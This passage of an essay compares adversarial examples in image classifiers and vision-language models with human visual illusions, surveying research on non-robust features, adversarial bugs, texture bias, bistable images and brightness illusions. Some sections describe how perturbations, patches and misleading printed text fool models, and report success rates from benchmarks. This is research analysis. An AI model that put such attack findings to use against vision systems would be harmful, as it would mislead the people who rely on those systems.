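|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new networks had learned something true about cats and deer from pictures whose labels all looked wrong to people.

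The result would also explain why perturbations made for one classifier often fool others. If the useful patterns are in the photographs, separately trained networks will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. The original perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

They concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The classifier uses whatever predicts the label, and people call the result bizarre because they have their own idea of which pictures are similar. The *Notes* reach a similar conclusion from the way networks are trained. A network is trained to do well on pictures like those in its training collection, which leaves large gaps around every example, so a network that behaves oddly there is "doing exactly what it's designed to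 do".

This argument shows that the model used real evidence, but not that it was right. The photograph is of a panda, and the pattern that normally goes with gibbons is there only because an attacker added it. The answer "gibbon" is therefore false, regardless of which images people find similar.

The use of real evidence doesn't distinguish the panda from human illusions either. On Gregory's account, the Müller-Lyer illusion also comes from applying a good rule to a picture that the rule doesn't suit. A network that applies a good rule about faint textures to a doctored photograph makes much the same mistake. If anything, the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues strengthen the case for classifying perturbations under general learned biases. The main difference is that people can see the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure but not the perturbation in the panda photograph.

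### Doubts about non-robust features

Buckner recounts an objection from the researcher Eric Wallace that the second network might not have learned from the photographs at all. The wrong labels came from a classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures, so the experiment could have transferred what that classifier had learned to the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only knowledge of non-robust features was available to transfer. This is a good reply for the fixed wrong labels, where learning from the visible shapes could only have hurt the second network's accuracy.

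A more serious doubt is how widely useful these features are. An attacker can add the same meaningless mark to every training picture of a dog, and the mark will then predict "dog" perfectly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature that tells a model something about the world should not only predict labels in one kind of training but also help a model that learns in another way.

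They made one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, both extracted from classifiers trained on labels. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: to predict labels, to match altered copies of the same picture, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on natural pictures.

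On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the natural accuracy under all four methods. Non-robust features kept only 31 per cent under the worst method, even though the two had been almost equally useful in the original work with labels. Perturbations also carried over poorly between kinds of training, even when the network design was the same, though they carried over well between different designs trained on labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

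This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without refuting it. Their definition requires only that a feature predict the label, and these features still do. But a network that learns by filling in missing patches gets very little from them, which makes it harder to say that the patterns belong to pandas and gibbons themselves, where any sufficiently sharp observer could find them.

Some perturbations don't seem to use such features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often it happens. They repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent, fairly close to the original results. They then trained four more copies of a classifier that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting values. A perturbation that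 changes a real feature of the data should affect the other copies too. If it hardly affects them, the attacker has found a flaw specific to the attacked copy, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

The balance between bugs and features depended on the size of the perturbation. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64 per cent of successful attacks moved the other copies by less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. The share fell to 40 per cent at 3/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Bugs apparently need less change than features do, so a weak attack has to rely on them more.

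Crawford and colleagues also cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured both kinds of perturbed picture slightly, as engineers often do in training. Ordinary perturbed pictures kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time, while pictures designed to fool only one copy went back to their original label 86 per cent of the time. Networks trained on the second kind scored only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent on ordinary pictures, about what guessing would give.

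So a classifier may have mislabelled two pandas for different reasons, even if both have the same wrong label and are indistinguishable from the original. Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but the division still supports the view that one can tell little about an error's cause from its appearance. A bug is also a poor candidate for an illusion, because Gregory's examples are errors that most people share, whereas a bug resembles an error that one person makes and that person's identical twin does not.

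Other possible causes include the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to the fact that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features must share neurons and interfere with one another. An attacker can move the gibbon feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that share its neurons, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. This cause would belong at least partly in the column for network architecture.

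### Artefacts and the rainbow

Buckner proposes that some of the patterns in perturbed pictures are artefacts, a third possibility besides the real features and accidents considered so far. An artefact is a regular, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. It can carry information, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know where it came from.

One of Buckner's examples comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misrepresents the signal's height there. In a recording of a heartbeat, it might help a doctor time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous. Whether the overshoot counts as an error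 depends partly on what someone wants to know.

The alternative is that networks detect real patterns that human senses miss. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in a bird's feathers that are invisible to us. Buckner doesn't think the evidence yet shows which non-robust features are real patterns, like those in the feathers, and which are artefacts, like the overshoot. One suggested test is to study the same data with many different methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact. Li and colleagues later ran a very similar test, and their results suggest that the features are artefacts, at least the ones they extracted.

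Buckner includes perceptual illusions in the list of artefacts. If that is right, some adversarial examples and some illusions belong to the same broader category. The rainbow is a good test of this idea, because Gregory put it in the table but counted it as an illusion only for someone who takes it for an object like an arch.

The rainbow closely fits Buckner's description of artefacts in one respect. He describes artefacts as misleading until people understand their origin and often useful afterwards. A rainbow is regular and repeatable, and its position depends on the sun, the rain and the observer. Someone who tries to walk up to it has misunderstood it and is under an illusion. A person who understands it sees the same light without the illusion, and can use it as evidence that the sun is behind them and that there are drops of water ahead.

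A classifier, however, cannot reinterpret what it has detected. Its list of labels contains "gibbon" but not "a pattern that usually goes with gibbons", so labelling a perturbed image "gibbon" is always like expecting to touch the rainbow's arch. A person who sees a rainbow can learn what the colours are, but the classifier will go on giving the same label even if researchers come to understand the pattern perfectly.

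The comparison also shows that Buckner's category is rather broad. A camera beside the observer would photograph the rainbow, and a microphone would record the falling pitch of a passing train's horn, another of the examples. These effects are in the light or the sound before any observer processes it, whereas the overshoot appears only in the processing and lens flare only in the lens. Rogers excludes rainbows from illusions because we learn about physics from them and nothing about vision. If perturbations exploit patterns that depend on how a network learned, as Li and colleagues found, they are closer to lens flare than to the rainbow. We could then learn a good deal about the network from them, much as most psychologists want to learn about the perceiver from an illusion.

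### Whether an illusion needs a percept

The other reason for leaving perturbations out of the table applies to every classifier error. On this objection, an illusion is a matter of how something looks. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to a person who knows they are equal. A classifier computes scores, and the panda may not look like anything to it.

Tyler defines an illusion as a sensory experience that is "verifiable as aberrant by the experiencing organism". People can lay a ruler along the Café wall, for example, and see that the lines are straight. If the observer cannot make such a check, Tyler treats the perception as neither true nor illusory. An ordinary classifier fails both parts of this definition because it is not an organism with experiences, and it processes the picture once without checking anything.

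A defender of machine illusions can reply that Gregory's definition requires less. It requires only that perceptions differ systematically from simple measurements. A classifier's errors also recur, and its labels can be compared with a standard, no matter who makes the comparison.

Taken by itself, this reply would count too many things as illusions. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high departs systematically from measurement, but nobody would say it has an illusion of weight. Gregory's definition also refers to "sensed" discrepancies, and he holds that perceptions resemble scientific hypotheses but are also "psychologically projected into external space and accepted as our most immediate reality". The scale forms no hypothesis, whereas a classifier arguably does, because it uses what it learned from earlier pictures to infer an object that the pixels alone don't determine.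 But there is no reason to think that an ordinary classifier projects anything into a space around it.

How much this matters depends on which part of Gregory's table is used. His causes in rules and object knowledge are faults in inference, which a system can make without having experiences. The appearance classes are harder to apply to a classifier because they describe what an observer sees. Without a percept, choosing a class requires other details, such as a comparison of two lengths or a report of an edge. A single label provides almost no such detail, so in practice the panda fits three classes equally well.

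Tyler's idea of checking can also be separated from experience. A model could crop or flip a picture and classify it again. Based on Crawford and colleagues' figures, this check would usually expose a perturbation designed to fool one copy, but it would expose very few ordinary perturbations. The ordinary ones are more like human illusions in this respect, because the Müller-Lyer lines also look unequal the second time. To discover the error, the model would need an independent measurement, as people do.

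Psychologists dispute the concept of illusion even for human perception. *A Critique of the Concept of Illusion* (2017) argues that nobody has found a satisfactory way to separate illusory from accurate perception, so either all perceptions are illusions or none are. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, reviews such criticisms and concludes that the notion is "still viable" if suitably reformulated. The reformulated notion is narrower than Gregory's. As Rogers describes it, a classical illusion has a target and a context, and changing the context alters how the unchanged target looks. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the line is the target and the fins are the context.

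Small perturbations do badly on this test because the attacker may change every pixel in the picture, including those that show the panda, so no target stays the same while its surroundings change. An adversarial patch does better, because placing it beside a panda can change the label without altering the panda's pixels. This is one principled reason to treat patches and perturbations differently, although engineers usually call both adversarial examples. Even a patch would be a doubtful case, because Todorović's classical illusions concern features such as size, shape and colour, while a patch changes the label the classifier gives an object.

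Rogers would probably call neither of them an illusion. In Rogers's view, many so-called illusions are "just how the system works", and people call them illusions only until someone explains them. The linear account is an attempt at that kind of explanation. But Rogers says the same about after-effects of motion and colour, and doubts that the Müller-Lyer figure is an illusion either. This argument is therefore a reason to use the word carefully, but it gives no reason to think that machines differ from people.

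Rogers's point about the Ames room is more helpful here. Nobody looking through the peephole could have told it from a rectangular room. But the perturbed panda's pixels differ from those of any gibbon photograph, and people can see that the animal is a panda, so the classifier had enough information and used it badly.

### Images that people cannot tell apart

The usual definition of a small perturbation limits how much the pixels change and assumes that people won't notice. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, starts from what people can notice. Two different pictures are Doppelgängers if an observer, in a given context, cannot know that they are distinct. They are adversarial Doppelgängers if a classifier also gives them different labels. In one example, most people cannot tell two pictures of a cat apart, but the classifier MobileNetV2 labels one a Persian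 and the other a tabby.

Many standard adversarial examples fail this stricter test. Kamberov shows a picture of a Labrador that a classifier labels a Weimaraner after the kind of attack that Goodfellow and colleagues invented. People can readily see that the original and altered pictures differ, but they still see the same dog. "Looks the same" can therefore mean that people can't find a difference or only that they don't care about it, and a limit on pixel changes guarantees neither.

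With true Doppelgängers, the two cat pictures measurably differ, but the person fails to perceive the difference. Gregory eventually called such failures confounded ambiguity. In Gregory's scheme, then, the human observer has the ambiguity rather than the classifier. The classifier correctly separates two distinct pictures but mistakes the difference between them for a difference of breed.

Kamberov also proves that some classification problems have no solution that avoids these errors, because A can be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A and C are visibly different. Suppose people cannot tell two greys apart if their brightness differs by less than 2 per cent. If a dark grey is made 1 per cent brighter 70 times, it ends up about twice as bright, and anyone can see the difference between the first grey and the last. A classifier that calls the first "dark" and the last "light"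 must change its answer at some step, and there it gives different labels to two greys that look identical. Training cannot prevent this, because the task itself requires a sharp border.

The proof doesn't excuse the panda error in the same way. An artist could presumably turn a panda into a gibbon through a long series of changes, each too small to notice, and every classifier would have to switch labels somewhere in the series. But the proof doesn't require the switch to come right beside a clear photograph of a panda, where people have no doubt about the answer. A classifier that switched halfway through, among pictures that people also hesitate over, would satisfy the proof and make a much more human kind of error.

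## Ambiguous images and classifiers

If people also hesitate over the pictures on which a classifier changes its label, the pictures themselves are ambiguous. Gregory eventually distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. One occurs when information is missing, as when a dark shape on a misty road might be a cow or a parked car. The other occurs when a picture contains good evidence for two conflicting readings. The duck–rabbit drawing contains good evidence for both animals, but one head cannot belong to both. Each reading is possible by itself, unlike a figure that cannot exist. Figure–ground pictures are similar. In the best known, the outline of a vase is also the outline of two faces in profile.

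Gregory didn't fully separate the two kinds of ambiguity. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that the misty skies in Turner's paintings let the viewer's brain flip from one possibility to another, so vagueness can also produce flipping. He also noted in *Ambiguity of 'ambiguity'* that people settle on one size and distance for an object without considering the others that would fit. Whether the observer feels doubt is therefore an unreliable guide to the kind of ambiguity. A better test is to give the observer a clearer view, which resolves the ambiguity of a misty scene but not that of the duck–rabbit.

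### Different evidence, same probabilities

Softmax hides this difference. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "duck", "rabbit" and "lorry". It gives the duck–rabbit drawing raw scores of 3, 3 and 0, because both animals fit well. It gives a foggy photograph of some animal 0, 0 and −3, because neither animal fits well and a lorry fits even worse. The probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in both cases, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the photograph's scores are all 3 lower.

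The raw scores would distinguish these two invented cases, but they are less reliable with a real classifier. Ordinary training depends only on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't push the model to give clear pictures higher scores overall than foggy ones. A multi-label classifier is better suited to this, because it usually converts each score z into a separate probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and its training depends on how high the scores are. A score of 3 becomes 0.95 and a score of 0 becomes 0.50, so the two animals would get 0.95 each for the drawing and 0.50 each for the photograph.

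But a duck standing beside a rabbit could also get 0.95 for both labels. To tell that scene from the duck–rabbit, a model would have to represent whether the labels apply to one object or two.

### Why a classifier does not flip

People who keep looking at the duck–rabbit see it switch between a duck and a rabbit. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) summarises the main explanations. The neural connections behind the current interpretation may tire, so that the other one takes over. Random activity in the brain may also cause a switch, as can attention or motivation. In each explanation, something in the observer changes while the picture stays the same.

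A fixed feed-forward classifier does not switch between readings in this way. It processes each viewing independently, so it gives the duck–rabbit the same scores every time. A vision-language model can vary its answers, because it may choose its words partly at random and users can reword the question. But Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) argue in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* that neither kind of variation would amount to human-like switching. One reason is that random answers do not depend on earlier ones. A model that answers "duck" 60 per cent of the time is no more likely to answer "rabbit" after ten ducks in a row, whereas a person becomes more likely to see the rabbit once the duck reading has weakened with fatigue.

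Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that a closer counterpart would be a model that collects new evidence by shifting its gaze, cropping or zooming in. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes another candidate, a classifier that can also generate images and that revises a picture over repeated sampling steps. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, some versions of the model drift towards the texture and others settle more firmly on the shape. The change happens over time and without a new question, but the revised picture is no longer the original, and a drift in one direction is more like settling on one reading than flipping between two. A real counterpart would hold one reading, leave it and later return to it while the picture and the question stayed fixed, with the timing depending on how long it had held each reading.

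### A cat in elephant skin

Much of the evidence on competing readings comes from pictures that combine two sources. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, long the standard design for classifiers.) People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the period, was 22.1 per cent.

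The picture of a cat in elephant skin shows that such a conflict can be far from a tie. The cat was obvious to people, but ResNet-50 gave it almost no probability. The model's three highest labels were Indian elephant with 63.9 per cent, indri (a kind of lemur) with 26.4 and black swan with 9.6. It gave the same three labels, in the same order, to a picture of elephant skin alone.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same network design on them. The share of classifications that matched shape rather than texture rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The preference for texture belongs under general learned biases in the machine version of Gregory's table, because new training pictures changed it across many categories while the design stayed the same.

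Later work has cast doubt on the test. Geirhos and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed pictures from the same set to 88 people and measured how much they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues also let convolutional networks answer with any of their labels, whereas the original test counted only the 16 categories. The networks named the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent, so about three-quarters of their answers named neither. Many of these pictures were therefore closer to being unclear, like mist, than to having two clear readings, like the duck–rabbit.

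Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised two more objections. The texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an unfair advantage with networks. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the models' shape scores, which supports the first objection.

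Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by removing one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape. After the same shuffling, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 per cent. The ResNet-50 with older training seems to have depended more on small-scale shape than on texture.

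Newer models lean towards shape, though less than people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of vision-language models on the original pictures and found that they classified by shape between 53 and 74 per cent of the time when they had to pick a category. Even the best prompts only moved one model between 49 and 72 per cent. Instructions had a limited effect on people too, who still chose the shape about 70 per cent of the time when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it. Using cleaner pictures that show shape and texture separately, Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The strong preference for texture now appears to be a feature of older networks that the original test exaggerated.

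### Misleading words

An apple with a note reading "iPod" can also be labelled in two ways, and a model's size strongly affects which label it chooses. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, printed the name of one object across a photograph of another and asked recent vision-language models which of 16 options best described the image. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the object over the word 29.4 per cent of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so 96.5 per cent of the time. The rate for InternVL3.5 models rose similarly with size, from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent. People chose the object 67.5 per cent of the time, so the word distracted them more than it did the largest models.

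Choosing the word wasn't clearly a mistake, because the picture contained both the word and the object, and the question didn't specify which one to identify. When prompts asked for the text, all four models tested chose the word more than 98 per cent of the time. Prompts that asked for the object worked nearly as well, so the models could identify either one when the question specified which.

Following misleading text is more clearly an error when the question has only one right answer. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographs and asks models where the photographs were taken. When asked for the country, Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the text in 37.7 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.8 per cent. When asked whether the text and the scene agreed, Gemini-2.5-Flash detected only 35.2 per cent of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini only 13.9 per cent. The results show that a model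 can follow misleading text without reporting a conflict. Current models may do better, since both of these are older than the models in the 2026 tests by Gavrikov and colleagues.

### Photographs with several right labels

ImageNet records one label for each photograph, even if the photograph shows objects from several of its categories. A picture of a desk might contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. If the recorded label is "keyboard", the answer "mouse" counts as wrong, although the classifier has correctly named something on the desk. The error comes from allowing only one answer, since nothing is missing from the picture and no object in it has two identities.

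In 2026, Gavrikov and colleagues created a controlled version of this problem by placing photographs of two different objects side by side. Both objects were among the options, but the model could choose only one. An ideal model would presumably have divided its probability evenly. The tested models gave most of it to one object, although they divided it more evenly than in the other conflicts, such as those between a word and an object. In the word conflicts, Gemma-4-12B gave the less favoured option an average of about 2 per cent of the two options' combined probability, and InternVL3.5-8B gave it about 17 per cent. An even split like the one in the softmax example is therefore unusual in practice, even for pictures that fully support two answers.

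So recent models still have this problem when they must give a single label, but it largely disappears when the question is more specific. The same four models almost always named the correct object when the prompt asked about the left or right half of the picture. A model allowed to answer in words can also list the objects it detects.

### Bistable pictures in vision-language models

Psychologists call a picture with two incompatible readings bistable. In 2024, Panagopoulou and colleagues published a benchmark of 29 such pictures. They tested twelve models, all now old, mostly by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to descriptions of the two readings. Most models strongly favored one reading. Changing a picture's brightness or tint made little difference, and rotating it made more. The wording of the question and the labels also had large effects on some models.

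At the strongest settings of brightness and tint, the picture became a single flat colour, yet most models kept similar preferences, so at least part of the preference for "duck" did not depend on the drawing. The models' choices matched people's first impressions poorly, but most of the human answers came from only three students.

Two studies from 2026 examined the models' internal workings as well as their answers. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, studied LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose vision stage converts a picture into numbers that its language stage uses to write an answer. Agate collected 40 captions for each of 83 bistable pictures. The captions clearly favoured one reading for 38 pictures. For ten others, nearly all the captions gave neither reading, as in "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When Agate asked directly which reading was right, the model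 chose one for all ten, although its answers for three Necker cubes were split about evenly between views from above and below.

To find out where the model makes this choice, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the vision stage's activity into thousands of features, most of which are off at any moment. For example, Agate used unambiguous pictures of ducks and rabbits to identify 15 features for each animal. Agate could test 69 of the bistable pictures this way, and the features for both readings were active in 50. These included all 12 duck–rabbits and 13 of 14 Necker cubes, but only 7 of 16 pictures of the face–vase type. Agate concluded that the vision stage keeps both readings and that the language stage selects one.

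The evidence for this is weaker than the figure of 50 out of 69 suggests. Agate counted rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level in pictures of ducks alone. By that standard, about half of all plain duck pictures would also count as having a second reading. The results for the duck–rabbits and the cubes are well above this baseline, but the result for the face–vase pictures is not.

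Agate also tried to change the captions by strengthening one set of features. At the highest setting, 4 of the 12 duck–rabbits received rabbit captions, but none of the seven pictures that can be seen as a young or an old woman received a caption that chose between the two. The study covered one model and did not compare these features with randomly chosen ones. But Gavrikov and colleagues had found in 2024 that the language stage also tends to commit to one answer when shape and texture conflict. In the three models they examined, one answer received nearly all the probability, and in one of those models the top two answers were the shape and the texture only 17.7 per cent of the time.

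Takatsuki and colleagues studied what makes a model choose one animal over the other in the duck–rabbit. They used a well-known version of the image. In case the models had memorised it, they also used 50 new drawings from an image generator, each showing a duck in one position and a rabbit after a quarter turn. For each new drawing, they made a picture of a duck beside a rabbit and pictures of each animal alone. They tested five models from the LLaVA family and four others.

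Turning the well-known duck-rabbit drawing by a few degrees changed which animal LLaVA-1.5-7B rated as more probable. A red circle near the duck's beak shifted the answer towards the duck, and one near the rabbit's mouth shifted it towards the rabbit, roughly matching where people look when they see each animal. Verbal hints such as "It starts with 'r'" also shifted the answer towards the hinted animal in most of the models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints about the first letter raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous drawings, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 on pictures of the other animal alone. This is good evidence that the hints selected a reading that the drawing supported, because a response to the words alone should have appeared with both kinds of picture.

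The answers also usually named only one animal. When asked for every animal in the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned only about 10 per cent probability to answers naming more than one, near the angle where the two readings were equally likely. For a duck beside a rabbit, it assigned such answers at least 98 per cent. When asked to count the objects, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the ambiguous drawings and "2" for the pairs, with a probability of at least 0.87. The models could therefore distinguish an ambiguous drawing from a pair of animals, a difference that separate label probabilities do not show.

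Takatsuki and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B may name only one animal in an ambiguous drawing partly because it counts only one object. They copied small pieces of the vision stage's output for a picture of two animals into the model's processing of an ambiguous drawing. A few of these pieces made the model more likely both to count two objects and to add a second animal to its answer.

A figure–ground picture of a raven and a bear gave a different result. Three of the LLaVA models assigned a lower probability to there being only one object, and 43 to 51 per cent probability to answers that named both animals. The other two models' answers gave one object and named one animal. The figure and ground can be two separate things that share a border, whereas the duck and the rabbit occupy the same area of the picture.

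Both 2026 studies used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not hold for the strongest current ones. Takatsuki and colleagues describe the models' answers and the calculations behind them, but make no claim about what the models experience.

### Several failures under one name

Gregory's ambiguity class describes pictures fairly well, but it covers several kinds of machine failure, which differ even in whether the answer is wrong. "Duck" is a correct but incomplete answer to the duck–rabbit, and so is "mouse" for the desk. A model that infers the country from a misleading sign gives a wrong answer. A confident answer about an animal in thick fog is unjustified even if it turns out to be right.

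The model's probabilities do not distinguish an unclear image from one with two good readings. A foggy photograph can produce a tie between labels, while a picture with two excellent readings can produce near certainty about one. An adversarial image might also produce near certainty if its small perturbation were a hidden second reading. The machine version of Gregory's table sorts errors by the model's answer, so it would put the foggy photograph in the ambiguity row and often leave the duck–rabbit out of it.

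The class is easier to defend if it includes only pictures in which one object has two incompatible identities and the model responds to evidence for both. Takatsuki and colleagues' controls come close to testing whether a picture belongs, because they show whether the model counts one object or two and whether a hint works only when the picture supports it. The failure would then be that the model doesn't mention the second reading. This may be easy to correct, since some models named both animals when Takatsuki and colleagues told them there were two.

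## Distortions of size, brightness and shape in classifiers

In machine learning, "distortion" usually means damage to the input, such as noise, blur or lost contrast. Gregory used the word for a misjudged quantity, such as a length or a brightness, which can occur even when the picture is flawless. Engineers would call a heavily blurred photograph distorted, but if the blur left a classifier with nearly equal probabilities for two labels, Gregory would have counted the result as an ambiguity.

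An ordinary classifier can't reveal distortions of size, brightness or shape, because its labels don't include quantities. Researchers have got round this by reading a quantity from the activity inside the network, or by studying networks that produce a new picture, in which they can measure brightness and colour directly.

### Reading a length from inside a network

Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, provide pictures and programs for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology. For most illusions they suggest a decoder, a small extra network that learns to read one quantity from one layer of a larger network. The larger network stays frozen, so training changes only the decoder. In its simplest form, the decoder computes

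estimated length = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n + b,

where a₁ to a_n are the activities of the layer's units, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The researchers train the decoder on scrambled Müller-Lyer figures, in which the fins are detached from the line and lie anywhere in the picture. The decoder learns to estimate length with fins present, but none of the training figures would fool people. The researchers then test it on proper figures. If the layer's activity contains the illusion, the decoder should overestimate lines with outward fins and underestimate lines with inward fins, and sharper fins should produce larger errors.

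Both estimates must also be reasonably accurate. Suppose the line is 100 pixels long. Estimates of 108 with outward fins and 94 with inward fins would resemble the human illusion. Estimates of 60 and 40 differ in the same direction, but a decoder this inaccurate can't measure lines in these figures, so the difference is little evidence of an illusion.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks, most of which score well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brains and behaviour. Most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of a line change how long it looks, even in the layer where the fins made the most difference. Results were mixed for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. Most networks made the human error on the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical stacked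 arcs looks longer, but some estimates were about ten times the true size.

The results for individual layers are even less consistent. The network that best separated the two Ebbinghaus conditions did so in the wrong direction. One large network, DeiT3, produced the human pattern for the Müller-Lyer figures in its middle layers, but the decoder on its final layer badly underestimated both kinds of line. Many decoders trained on scrambled figures failed on the test figures, and some even predicted negative sizes. Biscione and colleagues suspect that the decoders were too simple or had too little training.

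These results therefore don't show that the networks lack the Müller-Lyer illusion, which earlier studies reported in the later layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-101. A useful control would be to attach the fins to lines of different lengths and check that the decoder ranks them correctly. *MindSet* already includes similar pictures for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make the upper of two equal bars look longer.

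A reliable test would also help assess Gregory's explanation that the fins trigger a rule learned from corners seen in depth. Biscione and colleagues note that fish also show the illusion, and take this as a sign that it comes from the basic architecture of visual systems rather than from visual experience. If they are right, the illusion belongs in a different column of the machine version of Gregory's table.

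### Networks that repair photographs

The evidence on brightness and colour is clearer. Engineers train restoration networks to recover clean photographs from copies they have deliberately damaged. The networks learn to remove this damage, which engineers call distortion, but some also get the brightness or colour of undamaged pictures wrong, which is distortion in Gregory's sense.

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three very small networks. One removed noise, one removed blur, and one corrected for the colour of the lighting, a task related to human colour constancy. They then gave the networks five classic illusions. In the first four, identical grey targets look different because of their surroundings. In the fifth, the Chevreul illusion, each band of uniform grey looks lighter at one edge and darker at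 the other.

| Greyscale illusion | Noise removal | Blur removal | Colour constancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon (squares in a grid) | Human direction | Opposite | Opposite |
| Hong-Shevell (rings) | Human direction | Human direction | Human direction |
| White (bars among stripes) | Human direction | Human direction | Human direction |
| Luminance gradient (circles) | Human direction | Human direction | Human direction |
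| Chevreul (bands) | Not reproduced | Human direction | Not reproduced |

People usually experience a weaker illusion when the pattern is larger, and the noise-removal network likewise stopped showing the greyscale Dungeon illusion once the squares were 8 pixels wide. But the network's illusion also nearly vanished when the team made the pattern smaller, which doesn't happen in people. In a version of the network with much larger filters, shrinking the squares from 4 pixels to 3 reversed the direction of the error, so a network's fixed design can determine which way it errs.

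Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues tested slightly deeper networks in a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They found that the simpler networks' illusions went in the same direction as people's in about 80 per cent of cases. A 17-layer network that was far better at removing noise showed almost no illusions, because it hardly changed the pictures.

Larger models can still show strong effects. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise in many steps. *The Art of Deception* (Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran this process backwards, gradually turning illusions into noise, and measured the targets along the way. After ten steps, the targets had become darker in all 22,366 brightness illusions, as they do for people. This was an easy test, since the model's image compressor alone darkened the targets in 73 per cent of the pictures.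 The diffusion process darkened them by at least 20 per cent in 84 per cent of the pictures, while the compressor did so in none.

The team also used a diffusion model to design new illusions and showed them to 15 people. In 64 per cent of cases, the observers said that two identical targets differed, compared with 13 per cent for control pictures. This suggests that the model can predict illusions beyond a few famous examples.

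### A classifier and the scintillating grid

The scintillating grid has grey lines on a black background and white dots where the lines cross. People see dark spots flickering inside the dots. Sun and Dekel (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained Deep Neural Network Exhibits Illusion-Like Response to the Scintillating Grid*, found an illusion-like response in VGG-19, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They varied the dots from black (0) to white (1) and measured how much the final layer's response differed from its response to black dots.

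As the dots got lighter, the difference peaked at a whiteness of 0.55 and then fell, as though the whiter dots had become more like black ones, when one would expect it to keep growing. An earlier experiment with eight people had put the threshold for the illusion at about 0.60. Without the grid lines, people don't see the illusion, and the network's response rose steadily.

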